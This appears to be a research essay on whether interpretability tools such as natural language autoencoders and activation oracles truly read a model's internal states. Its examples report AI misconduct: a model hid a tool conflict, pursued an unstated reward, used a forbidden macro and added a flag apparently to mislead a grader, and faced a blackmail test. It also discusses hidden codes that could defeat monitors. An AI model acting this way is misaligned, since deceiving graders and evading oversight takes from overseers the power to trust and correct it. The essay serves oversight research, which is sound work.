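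In the other investigation, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. According to the NLA's text, the model had worked out 491 in advance and gone back to it. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each component found by a sparse autoencoder contributed to an output. A component for "ends in 91" was already active while the model read the problem, and it contributed more to the answer than one for "ends in 92" that came from the tool's result.

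The graph supports the NLA's account of where 491 came from. The NLA's text also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. The graph is not evidence for or against that interpretation, which rests on where in the transcript the NLA mentioned deception.

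### Changing a planned rhyme

The reconstructor also lets researchers edit the model's activations. When asked to continue a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 ends the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's explanation of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation. They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break.

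When they made the addition strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. They put the success rate at roughly 50%, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text didn't change Opus 4.6's rhyme, but it worked consistently on an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

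The edited explanation is the one with the invented white jacket. The jacket appeared in both versions, so subtracting one from the other removed most of its effect. A successful edit therefore supports the words that changed but provides little evidence about the rest of the explanation.

Adding "mouse" to a model's activations might also make it write "mouse" whether or not it had planned a rhyme. A further experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt said that even numbers earned a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one, without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and added the resulting difference in activations at one token of the system prompt. This produced odd answers more often than adding a random direction did, although the edit contained no number. The set-up was fragile, and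 the researchers could not reproduce the original behaviour through the company's public interface.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give a more cautious reading. The added direction carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. The experiment shows that some state affects the choice, but that state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a leaning toward certain outputs. This seems right, though knowing that such a state exists would still be useful for many audits.

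The LessWrong post *Models are blind outside the J-space, NLAs aren't* describes a test that added the direction for a known concept to a model's activations on neutral text, then checked whether the NLA named the concept. At a strength where the concept made up only a minor part of the activation, the NLA named it 46% of the time. It never named the concept when the direction wasn't added, and adding random directions didn't produce a concept either. So the NLA does respond to what is in the activation, at least for simple concepts such as a country.

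### Could the two models share a code?

The verbalizer's reward depends on the reconstructor, not on whether a human can understand the explanations, so the two could develop a hidden code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by altering explanations and measuring how far the FVE fell. Shuffling the passages, paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered it only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Removing contradictions or cutting the text to two or three sentences lowered it much more, but those changes also take out information. The researchers found little evidence of a code.

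Some codes could still survive translation. In the two-number example, suppose the verbalizer wrote "test" for (1, 0) and "real user" for (0, 1), and the reconstructor had learned to read the words in the same reversed way. The FVE would still be 0.64, although every explanation would be false. Replacing "test" with "evaluation" might not expose the swap, because the reconstructor could treat the two words alike. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that if the verbalizer relabels its texts in any consistent way and the reconstructor undoes the relabelling, every reconstruction score stays the same. So no reconstruction score can guarantee that the words mean what a reader takes them to mean.

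The proof shows that a wholesale swap is possible, but training is unlikely to produce one because both halves begin with Claude's descriptions in ordinary English. Smaller swaps do arise in artificial settings. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained small NLAs on stories and marketplace scenes built from templates, so the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs of standard training, the pair came to rely on some false wording. When a reconstructor that had never trained with that verbalizer read the same text, the reliance on false wording mostly disappeared, but the reliance on true claims remained.

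Denamganaï ran a similar swap on the NLAs released for two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For Qwen, an outside reconstructor did no worse with the explanations than the one trained with the verbalizer. For Gemma, the original reconstructor did better on some tests, which suggests that it and the verbalizer shared some private conventions. This check is stricter than paraphrasing, and an overseer could ask for it on any NLA.

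### What the tool makes up

A simpler problem is that the NLA can confabulate, meaning that it makes fluent statements with no basis in what they are supposed to describe. To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary texts and had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, pick out the claims about each text and judge them. On a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA got the subject right but wrongly said that the passage mentioned a particular chronicle. This error was typical in that even false claims were usually related to the passage.

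The tool's claims about general themes were more reliable than its claims about details. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that the Opus 4.6 NLA was right in 64% of its claims about themes, 28% of those about named things and 24% of those about details. An overseer should therefore give much more weight to a claim that a conversation concerns a medical complaint than to a specific symptom the tool quotes.

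The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims appearing at several of them were more often true than claims appearing at only one. The ten readings aren't independent, though, because neighbouring activations share nearly all their context and the same verbalizer produced every reading.

The researchers also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to tell reliably whether any single claim was true.

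It is unclear whether training makes confabulation worse. For Anthropic's models, the confabulation rate stayed roughly flat. In Zhang and Turner's smaller NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, the share of claims that fitted the text fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) also found that unsupported details increased under the standard method, even as the explanations became more useful for predicting what a model would do.

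All these error rates are for claims about the text. Nobody has a comparable error rate for claims about what the model was thinking or trying to do.

### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction can't support those claims. Suppose an explanation has two parts: apologetic wording triggers a certain state, and in that state the model is choosing a gentle way to break bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, deleting the second part, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would hardly change the score. They compare this to a police line-up, where a witness may describe a suspect well enough to pick them out without knowing what the suspect did.

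They interpret the deletion test in the same way. False claims related to the passage mattered more to the reconstruction than unrelated false ones. One would expect this if the score measured how close the wording comes to the right region of the activation space, and true claims helped only because they tend to be close.

The argument is sound about the score, but its example is idealised. Šekrst and Geld accept that words about what a state does can change the reconstruction, as "reward" and "penalty" did. They reply that the score depends on where such words move the reconstruction, not on whether they are true.

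Zhang and Turner provide the most vivid evidence that an NLA can reach a high FVE even when few of its claims fit the text. For the warm start, they asked Claude to write false statements about each text instead of sincere analyses. After joint training, the NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the ordinary one, but only 0.7% of its claims fitted the text. Claude had usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly. This may explain much of the result, since an NLA whose warm start used only the final passage of each analysis, which covers the last token, reached 0.67.

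Training does remove some of what Claude puts in. When Zhang and Turner had Claude end every analysis by saying that Carthage must be destroyed, the sentence disappeared within 100 rounds of joint training. It was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. Falsehoods that vary with the text can help the reconstructor, so they may stay. These experiments used a small, older model and a fifth of the training texts Anthropic usually uses. The Opus 4.6 NLA was far more accurate than theirs despite its lower FVE of 0.61, which is another reason not to compare NLAs by FVE.

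Dingeto took 1,517 specific claims from explanations written by the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA, changed one claim at a time to a false alternative, and ran the reconstructor again. The reconstruction got noticeably worse in only about 2% of cases. The true share is probably higher, because the method is insensitive. In a control where the activation did encode a certain topic, a related test recovered that topic only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing whole explanations did little harm to the reconstruction, but masking their content words ruined it, so the reconstruction score seems to depend on the gist of the explanation.

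Dingeto thinks most of the missing details were never in the activation. If so, the verbalizer was filling gaps with what it learned in training, as a trained MRI network does.

Denamganaï tested what a reader can learn from the text. For each of about ninety real conversations per model, a language model wrote one true account and eight versions with one or two details changed. An AI judge then tried to pick the true one. Scores were scaled so that 0% is the judge's performance with evidence from the wrong conversation and 100% is perfect. The judge scored 12% with the Qwen NLA's text, about 25% with Gemma's, and 92% to 100% with the transcript. Readers did much better when the alternatives described other conversations. They could use the text to identify which conversation an activation came from, but it gave them little help in telling a true account of that conversation from a slightly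 false one.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the explanations as hypotheses to check by other methods, as they did with the Russian replies. They don't claim that a good reconstruction proves an explanation correct. Šekrst and Geld reply that this approach works best where people need it least. In one training session, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro against instructions and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The NLA's text described the line as a trick to mislead a grader. The transcript shows the macro and the line, but not the purpose. In its announcement, Anthropic described turning Claude's "thoughts" into text, and Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who had read only that would treat the purpose as established too.

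Šekrst and Geld propose listing claims about what a state does separately from claims that merely identify it, and marking the first kind as hypotheses until someone tests them. A researcher would edit the claim and check whether the reconstruction changes. If it does, the researcher can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation and observe the model's behaviour. This test takes little effort and is worth doing. But by Šekrst and Geld's own reasoning about rewards and penalties, it would not settle whether a word like "belief" was the right one.

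### Better tests and better training

Reconstruction and usefulness improve together at first. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that results on five kinds of question with known answers improved during training, though some gains were small. Bazzani and Mossing tracked training for longer on a small open model, Qwen3-8B. Scores on every test they used improved sharply in the first 100 rounds. Over the next 400, the reconstructions kept getting better, but the NLA became worse at showing how the model had solved mathematics problems and when a text was written. They suggest that training crowds out information that helps an auditor but contributes little to rebuilding the activation.

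They designed three of their tests to resemble an auditor's work:

- **Hidden knowledge.** Could the NLA's text reveal a blogger's age, the period of a book or a writer's native language? Qwen3-8B guessed these better from the NLA's descriptions of its own activations than from the documents themselves, under almost every wording of the question. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did far better than Qwen from the documents alone, so this advantage may not carry over to capable models.
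- **Misleading hints.** Qwen3-8B saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked by a black square, then one with a wrong option marked. If it chose the wrong option but answered correctly without the mark, the hint had misled it. A judge tried to tell such cases from ordinary mistakes using the NLA's text.
- **Made-up results.** A broken tool made a clerical task impossible, and Qwen3-8B invented the missing fact without admitting it. The NLA's text sometimes gave this away with phrases such as "mock license records". Transcripts without fabrication set off a false alarm only about 1% of the time, but the scores varied too much between training runs to compare versions of the tool.

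Bazzani and Mossing then gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a weighted average of activations from earlier in the text. These changes improved most scores, but not the score for hints. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that activations contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Denamganaï's results count against this, at least for other models. In a similar task, a probe could read from the activation whether a hint had caused the answer, so the information was present, but the NLA's explanations never mentioned the hint.

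To reduce confabulation, Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Opus 4.8 reward true claims and penalise false ones. When they did this throughout training, the text became vague. For a notice about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes, the ordinary NLA named two universities other than Cornell, while the one trained with this reward wrote "Academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation". When they used the reward only for the last 50 rounds, the checkable claims became substantially more accurate with little loss of detail.

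Others change the goal. Chen's Flow-NLA models the whole range of activations that an explanation leaves possible, because two explanations can lead to equally good single guesses while leaving very different ranges open. This kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of confabulation. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) reward a model for recovering the gist, names and numbers of the original text instead of for rebuilding activations. Their method recovered more gist and more detail than the best rival they tested, but an overseer with the transcript already knows what the text said.

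Dingeto would change the model under study. During its training, simple probes check that chosen facts remain readable in its activations, and the training penalizes the model when they don't. A new verbalizer for a small model trained this way named words from the text correctly about 45% of the time, compared with 6% without the change. A separate probe could pick out most of the verbalizer's false claims. But the method works only for facts chosen in advance, and it can't be added to a finished model without further training. It also shows only that a fact is present, not that the model uses it.

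Bazzani and Mossing's reward, called factuality supervision, doesn't cover claims about the model's inner state. They tell the judge that such claims "earn nothing and cost nothing", because it can't check them. The reward would therefore discourage the verbalizer from inventing a checkable detail, such as a white jacket, but it wouldn't stop the verbalizer from making up a motive for the model.

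## Do such tools report on the model or on themselves?

A verbalizer that makes up a motive may have guessed it from the text the model was reading or drawn it from its own training. Negative controls help show how much of a tool's output comes from such sources. Researchers can replace the network's weights with random numbers, so that it contains nothing learned, or give a language model the text without the activations.

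### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

The idea goes back to a 2018 test of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to a network's answer. Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, with random ones. Some kinds of map still looked plausible. They mostly traced the outlines of objects in the picture, which they could do regardless of what the network had learned.

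*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after the brain scan of the dead fish, collects later cases. Probes and sparse autoencoders have produced plausible explanations of random networks. Methods that search for the circuit of components behind a behaviour have done the same, as have methods that match a network's parts to the steps of a simpler algorithm.

In one of the paper's examples, a probe on BERT, an early language model, can tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance even when BERT's weights are random. The random network has learned nothing about sentiment, but a review containing "awful" still produces different activations from one containing "superb" because the words differ. The probe detects a property of the text that almost any network's activations would preserve.

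The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against alternatives. A researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to *B* random ones, then counts how many random networks, *k*, score at least as well as the trained one. The p-value is (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1), which is small when random networks rarely do as well. With 20 random networks, it is 1/21, or 4.8%, if none does as well as the trained one, and 2/21, or 9.5%, if one does.

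Some familiar findings look weaker under this test. Probes for sentiment beat random guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 random versions at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only at the middle layers. A third experiment used a small model, Pythia-160m, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the random versions kept the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it starts from for each token. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in coordinates. Adding random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained model's last layers scored clearly higher than that 38%. So the trained layers added something, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

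A layer that fails the test may still contain the information, but training may not have put it there. Heidari and colleagues compared their probe for test awareness with a random direction in a trained network, which tests something different. A comparison with a random network would help to show whether the probe's score depends on anything the model learned or only on how test questions are worded.

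A method that passes the test can still mislead, and the paper calls the test a low bar. For example, two pathways in a network might each be enough to produce a behaviour. A researcher who finds either one can present it as the explanation and still pass the test, because neither is an artifact of random weights. The paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits equally well. It exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. NLAs qualify for this exemption when researchers use them as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise, but not when someone presents an NLA's text as a finding.

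### Are the components real?

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this control to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on the Pythia family of open models and on copies with random weights. Since nobody can read tens of thousands of components, they used a common automatic check. A language model reads passages where a component is active and writes an explanation of what the component responds to. It is then given other passages with words marked as activating the component, and uses the explanation to judge which words are marked correctly.

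In the largest model, components from the random and trained networks got similar scores. Scores fell to near chance when Heap and colleagues fed the network fresh noise in place of each token, so not everything passes the check. But simple components pass easily, and an overseer learns almost nothing from a good explanation like "active on the word *file*". Components from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. The score didn't reflect this difference.

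Researchers who replied in a LessWrong discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, mostly blamed the scoring. One pointed out that Anthropic had tried random weights on a single-layer model in 2023 and found components for single tokens and others that nobody could make sense of. Heap and colleagues say they haven't shown that autoencoders fail on trained models. The replies are fair to the tool, but the scoring failure still matters because an overseer who receives thousands of automatic labels relies on the score.

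In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. Some versions had to keep the random directions they started with, or stay close to them. Others had to keep the random patterns that determine when each component becomes active. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's behaviour. However, the mildest restriction left considerable room for learning, because it let each direction move until its learned part was three-quarters as long as its random part.

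Their other experiment is harder to dismiss because they made the activations and knew which directions the autoencoders should recover. They mixed each activation from about 20 of 3,200 known directions, some much rarer than others. Four autoencoder designs all explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions. The best recovered 43%, nearly all of them common. If real activations resemble these, a sparse autoencoder is most likely to miss rare concepts, and the misconduct an overseer is looking for is usually rare.

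### Answering without the activations

Random networks are less useful for testing tools that write sentences, since such a tool can write fluently whatever input it receives. Removing the activations is a more informative control. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* for two forerunners of the NLA, Patchscopes and LIT (latent interpretation tuning). Patchscopes inserts an activation into a language model as it completes a prompt, usually without extra training. LIT trains a language model to answer questions about activations.

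Earlier researchers had tested both tools on simple facts. For example, the target model, the one under study, reads a text that mentions the United States, and the tool has to name the country's currency from the target model's activations. Li and colleagues gave the same questions and the original texts to an ordinary copy of the model, without the target model's activations. On Llama 3, the copy answered 64% of questions correctly on average, the same as LIT, while Patchscopes answered 38%. On Ministral, the copy got 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%.

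The tools may still have used the activations. LIT was never given the text, so it must have recovered "United States" from them. But the test doesn't show whether "dollar" came from the target or from LIT, since any competent language model could supply it. Li and colleagues showed that LIT could in practice have supplied such facts itself. They trained another model to rebuild the input text from the activations, then had a plain language model answer from the rebuilt text. With activations from every token, the plain model did about as well as LIT on most kinds of fact, scoring 82% on currencies against LIT's 79%, but it did worse on the positions athletes play.

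To separate the target's knowledge from the tool's, Li and colleagues needed facts that only the target had learned. They invented people, gave each a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained the target on their biographies. In one version, each person's attributes fitted the stereotypes associated with their name, and LIT named the right country 72% of the time. In a second version, they shuffled the attributes among the people, and LIT's score for countries fell to 3%. Its answers about the shuffled people matched the stereotypes better than they matched what the target had learned, which indicates that LIT had mostly been guessing from names.

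In the last version the names and attributes were entirely made up, so stereotypes were no help. Li and colleagues then varied which model had learned the facts. The table averages their results over the six attributes.

| Target had learned the facts | Describing model had learned the facts | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0% | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 24% | 35% |
| No | Yes | 27% | 37% |

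The tools did just as well when the target had never encountered these people, so the middle row alone doesn't show that they could read the target's knowledge. Some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible values and Patchscopes makes an attempt at every layer. But even guessing from the right list of values takes knowledge that this target didn't have.

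Li and colleagues tested small models, mostly on question answering, and still think such tools are promising. Their experiments didn't include NLAs, but an overseer can use the same control. In the case of the dependent user, someone could give several language models only the transcript and ask what kind of text it is. If they often call it a graded exercise, the NLA's phrase "a reward-model scoring example" adds little evidence about what Mythos 5.1 recognised.

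Zhao and colleagues build the same separation into their tool. It first writes out the text it recovers from the activation, and a separate model then answers questions from that text. An overseer can read the intermediate text to see what the answer is based on.

### Secrets that were never in the prompt

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In Karvonen, Chua and colleagues' *Activation Oracles* (2025), the oracle starts as a copy of the target. Its prompt contains a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and a placeholder token for each activation. At each placeholder, early in the oracle's processing, the software adds the target's activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h*, after rescaling *v* to the same length:

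h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The oracle receives only the direction of *v*. It learns from about a million examples. In some, it answers questions about the instructions a model was given, and in others it gives a yes-or-no classification of a text. In the largest group, it predicts the words just before or after the activation.

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracle on twenty copies of a model, each fine-tuned (trained further) to help a user guess a secret word without saying it. They took activations from prompts that didn't contain the word and asked the oracle to name it. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. They also made their own version of Li and colleagues' shuffled biographies, in which the prompt gave only a person's name. The oracles for three open models got about 14% of the attributes right, compared with about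 5% without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35% right.

These scores are low, but this is the right kind of test. The oracle can't find the secret word by reconstructing the prompt, because the word isn't in it. The word isn't in the oracle's weights either, because the oracle trained only on the original model, before the fine-tuning that planted the secret. If the oracle keeps naming the right word for each of twenty copies, it must be getting the words from the activations, unless it is lucky.

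Success on planted secrets is limited evidence, because fine-tuning a model on one narrow thing can leave a strong trace in all its activations. Karvonen and colleagues tried to avoid this by mixing in 90% ordinary chat, but Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, suspect that the problem remains. They pushed a model's activations very slightly toward the concept of pirates, and the oracle detected this before another language model could detect any change in the output. If fine-tuning works like a constant push, a planted secret is easier to detect than a suspicion that appears in a model's processing for only a few tokens.

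### Hens' eggs and the number 10

Jakkli and colleagues tried the released oracles for the Qwen3 models on more realistic tasks. A judge model rated 49.4% of the answers vague or generic. When asked what the model was unsure about, an oracle often answered that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which fits almost any mathematics problem. More specific answers were often made up. While the model worked on a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle described it as considering "the number of eggs laid by the first and second hens". When the model was about to answer an arithmetic problem, the oracle repeatedly gave the number 10, whether the answer was 138 or −8,369.

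Correct answers could be misleading too. Much of an oracle's training is predicting nearby words, so it can often answer by paraphrasing the text around the activation, which Jakkli and colleagues call text inversion. In 15 cases, they edited the model's earlier reasoning so that it would reconsider for a different reason, but left the probed tokens unchanged. The oracle's answer changed correctly in eight cases, and in all eight it repeated a keyword from just before those tokens. Oracles can also draw on their own knowledge, as Li and colleagues' tools did. In tests on a set of Chinese models that lie about politically sensitive topics, an oracle without activations answered at least as well as one with them.

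Their most careful control held the model's words fixed and changed the puzzle it was solving. They wrote pairs of puzzles in which one version left out a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. They then made the model produce the same neutral phrase, such as "That means we only need to", after both versions, using 54 such phrases. If the oracle were reading the model's state, it should have reported missing information more often after the incomplete puzzle. It gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 cases, and it never named the missing fact. The activations at those few tokens may not have contained any information about the problem, in which case no tool could have passed. A probe that succeeded on the same activations would have ruled this out.

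Some of the failures came from the scoring. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) re-examined sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to suit the user. The original oracle nearly always answered "No", so its accuracy was 50%. But it gave "Yes" a higher probability in the sycophantic cases, which produced an AUROC of 0.83. Jakkli and colleagues had reported only about 0.55 to 0.60, on a very small sample. Even an AUROC of 0.83 may not mean that the oracle detected sycophancy. In Jakkli and colleagues' version, only the sycophantic prompts stated the user's preference, so an oracle could do well by recovering that statement without detecting whether it influenced the model.

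Bauer and colleagues also improved the training. They had a language model split the target's reasoning in two and write questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. With this and other changes, the oracle invented fewer details and answered less vaguely, though they say it still hallucinates often.

Asking an oracle the same question repeatedly can expose some invented answers. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues' oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When at least eight of ten attempts agreed, the shared answer was right 94.3% of the time, but this happened in only 19.4% of cases. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that stated confidence was not a useful guide to accuracy for any of four oracles. One reported 100% confidence in both a right answer and a wrong one.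 Agreement can also mislead, since an oracle that answers 10 to every arithmetic problem would agree with itself perfectly.

An overseer also can't assume that a concept is absent because an oracle doesn't mention it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots for particular concepts, which a fine-tuned oracle can't put into words although they may be present in an activation. Comparing tools doesn't resolve this yet. Denamganaï gave the same activations to an oracle and an NLA, and the two texts shared only a minority of their concepts. The tools may have described different true things about the activations, but an overseer can't count on them to agree.

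### What would passing look like?

A tool passes the test if its answer changes with the model's state while everything else stays the same. Li and colleagues suggest finding questions that the target model and the describing model answer differently. The describing model should switch to the target's answer when it receives the target's activations, and not otherwise.

NLAs came closest to passing this test in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned three copies of each of four open models, training each copy to hide one of the words "moon", "ship" and "snow". They then gave every copy the same prompts, which contained none of these words, and used the released verbalizers without retraining them. At the prompt's tokens, the NLA's text mentioned the copy's own secret word 12% to 25% of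 the time, and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time.

Text inversion can't explain this, because the text was identical, and neither can the verbalizer's own knowledge, because each model's three copies shared one verbalizer. If the three words are equally likely beforehand, a text that names one of them is right about 68% of the time, even on the least favourable of these figures. That is useful evidence from a single token, but most tokens' texts name no secret word, and a concrete noun that training planted is about the easiest thing to look for.

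Anthropic's figures for test awareness come from a weaker comparison. The NLA's text showed far more signs of awareness in tests than in real conversations, but the tests and conversations contained different words, so a tool that responded only to test-like wording could produce the same gap. A check like the one the secret-word NLAs passed would have two versions of Mythos 5.1 read the same conversation with the dependent user, one that takes it for a test and one that takes it for real. To pass, the NLA would have to mention grading for the first version and rarely or never for the second.

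## How can an instrument be calibrated when nobody can check its answers?

To build those two versions of Mythos 5.1, researchers would have to confirm that one takes the conversation for a test and the other doesn't, which is what they want to use the NLA to find out. Calibrating an instrument means testing and adjusting it on cases whose answers people already know, and nobody has such cases for a model's unspoken recognition of a test. This resembles the experimenters' regress, in which people judge a detector by whether its results are correct but rely on the same detector to decide which results are correct. Seventeenth-century astronomers and nineteenth-century physicists overcame similar obstacles in different ways.

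### Ships and moons

In August 1609 Galileo carried a telescope up a bell tower in Venice and showed the city's senators ships that nobody could see with the naked eye until two hours later. The senators could check what they had seen when the ships came into port. In January 1610, through a stronger telescope, he saw points of light beside Jupiter that changed position from night to night. In March he announced that Jupiter had four moons.

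Observers could check a telescope's view of a distant ship when the ship reached port, but they couldn't check its view of Jupiter this way. In April 1610, Galileo showed his telescope to a group of scholars in Bologna. One of them, Martin Horky, wrote to the astronomer Johannes Kepler that it worked wonderfully on Earth but was misleading when pointed at the sky, where some single stars looked double. Horky was hostile to Galileo, but his objection was reasonable. A ship is a large object seen in daylight, whereas a star is a bright point on a black background, and an imperfect lens can easily surround a bright point with halos and false images. The telescope itself hadn't changed, as Humphreys' argument for trusting it requires, but Galileo was pointing it at a different kind of object.

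The dispute ended when other people saw the moons through other telescopes. Kepler borrowed a telescope in late August 1610, and he and his companions each drew what they saw in chalk before comparing their drawings. The Jesuit mathematicians at the Roman College had more trouble. Christopher Clavius, their senior member, reportedly laughed that someone would first have to build a telescope that put the moons there. But by the end of the year they had a better instrument and could see the moons too. In April 1611 Cardinal Bellarmine asked them about Galileo's discoveries, and they confirmed most of them. Clavius accepted what the telescope showed of the Moon but still doubted Galileo's interpretation that it had mountains, and thought that some parts of it might just be denser than others.

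These telescopes had much the same design, so they could have shared a fault. Galileo answered this concern in 1611 by offering ten thousand scudi, a large sum, to anyone who could make a telescope that produced moons around one planet and not around the others. A bad lens should put false moons beside every bright object, so anyone who turned the telescope from Jupiter to a bright star was running a negative control. The moons' regular orbits, which Franklin stresses, were also evidence against a flaw in the glass. The ships had given people a reason to take the telescope seriously, but evidence from the sky convinced them about Jupiter.

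### Thermometers with nothing to check against

Early makers of thermometers had no independent way to check their readings. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, explains the difficulty in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Nobody can see temperature, so people infer it from something they can see, such as the height of mercury in a tube, using a law that connects the two. To test that law, they would have to compare heights with true temperatures, which they could only get from a thermometer they already trusted.

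The choice of liquid made a large difference to a thermometer's readings. Suppose a maker fills three tubes with mercury, alcohol and water, marks the liquid's level on each in melting ice and in steam, and divides the space between the marks into 100 equal parts. According to nineteenth-century figures that Chang reprints, the alcohol thermometer reads 44 and the water thermometer 26 when the mercury thermometer reads 50. They agree at 0 and 100 only because the maker marked them that way, and at most one can be right between those points.

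In the eighteenth century, Jean-André De Luc tried to find out which liquid made the most accurate thermometer by mixing equal amounts of water at the freezing and boiling points. He expected the mixture to be at 50 degrees, and mercury came closest. But he assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree it warms, and nobody could test that without a reliable thermometer.

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a test that avoided such assumptions. A body can have only one temperature at a time, so if a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, all thermometers of that type must agree with one another. Chang calls this comparability. Mercury thermometers failed the test. Two made from different kinds of glass, both correct at 0 and 100°C, differed by several degrees near 350°C, because the glass expands as well as the mercury, and different kinds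 of glass expand differently. Air thermometers, which use the pressure of trapped air, still agreed to within a few tenths of a degree when Regnault varied how much air they contained.

Regnault knew that thermometers can agree and all be wrong, so he claimed only that air thermometers had passed a test that mercury thermometers had failed. In that test, he deliberately changed things that shouldn't have affected a true reading. The laboratories that saw mesosomes also agreed with one another, but they had all prepared their samples the same way. Regnault's test is most useful for rejecting instruments, and it doesn't require anyone to know even one correct answer.

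Chang calls the longer history "epistemic iteration". People start with a standard they know is imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then correct the original with the new one. The earliest instruments, thermoscopes, had no scale and showed only whether something was getting warmer or colder. People trusted them because they mostly agreed with the sense of touch. A thermoscope in melting ice always returned to the same height, which gave makers a reason to use melting ice as a fixed point. Later, people used thermometers to correct their sense of touch. Water from a deep well feels warm in winter and cool in summer, but a thermometer shows its temperature hardly changes. William Thomson (Lord Kelvin) then defined temperature without reference to any particular substance. He and James Joule used ordinary thermometers to measure how far real gases depart from the ideal, and physicists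 used the results to correct gas thermometers.

A mathematician can find the square root of 2 in a similar way, by guessing 1 and then averaging the guess with 2 divided by the guess. This gives 1.5, and repeating the step gives 1.417 and then 1.4142. The first guess can be wrong because the rule corrects it. Mathematicians can prove that these answers get closer to the true value. Physicists had no such proof for temperature, and could only see that their instruments agreed more closely and that their laws fitted more of their measurements.

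### Moving a belief that nobody can see

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a problem like the thermometer makers' when they used NLAs to look for test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to replace it and is having an affair, and the test is whether the model will blackmail him. In one run it didn't, and its reasoning never mentioned a test, but the NLA's text included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that they can't check this, because nobody can observe what the model believed. So they changed things that should make the model more or less likely to think it was being tested, and checked whether the NLA's readings moved in the expected direction.

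For each transcript, the researchers chose 50 tokens at random from the model's responses and ran the NLA on each. A grader then judged whether each piece of text the NLA produced showed awareness of a test. It had to ignore text that only described a test-like format. For example, it counted "this is a safety evaluation context" but not a mention of an Indian chemistry exam. A transcript counted as showing awareness if any of its 50 pieces did. Two of the researchers graded 186 pieces by hand, and the grader matched them 97% of the time.

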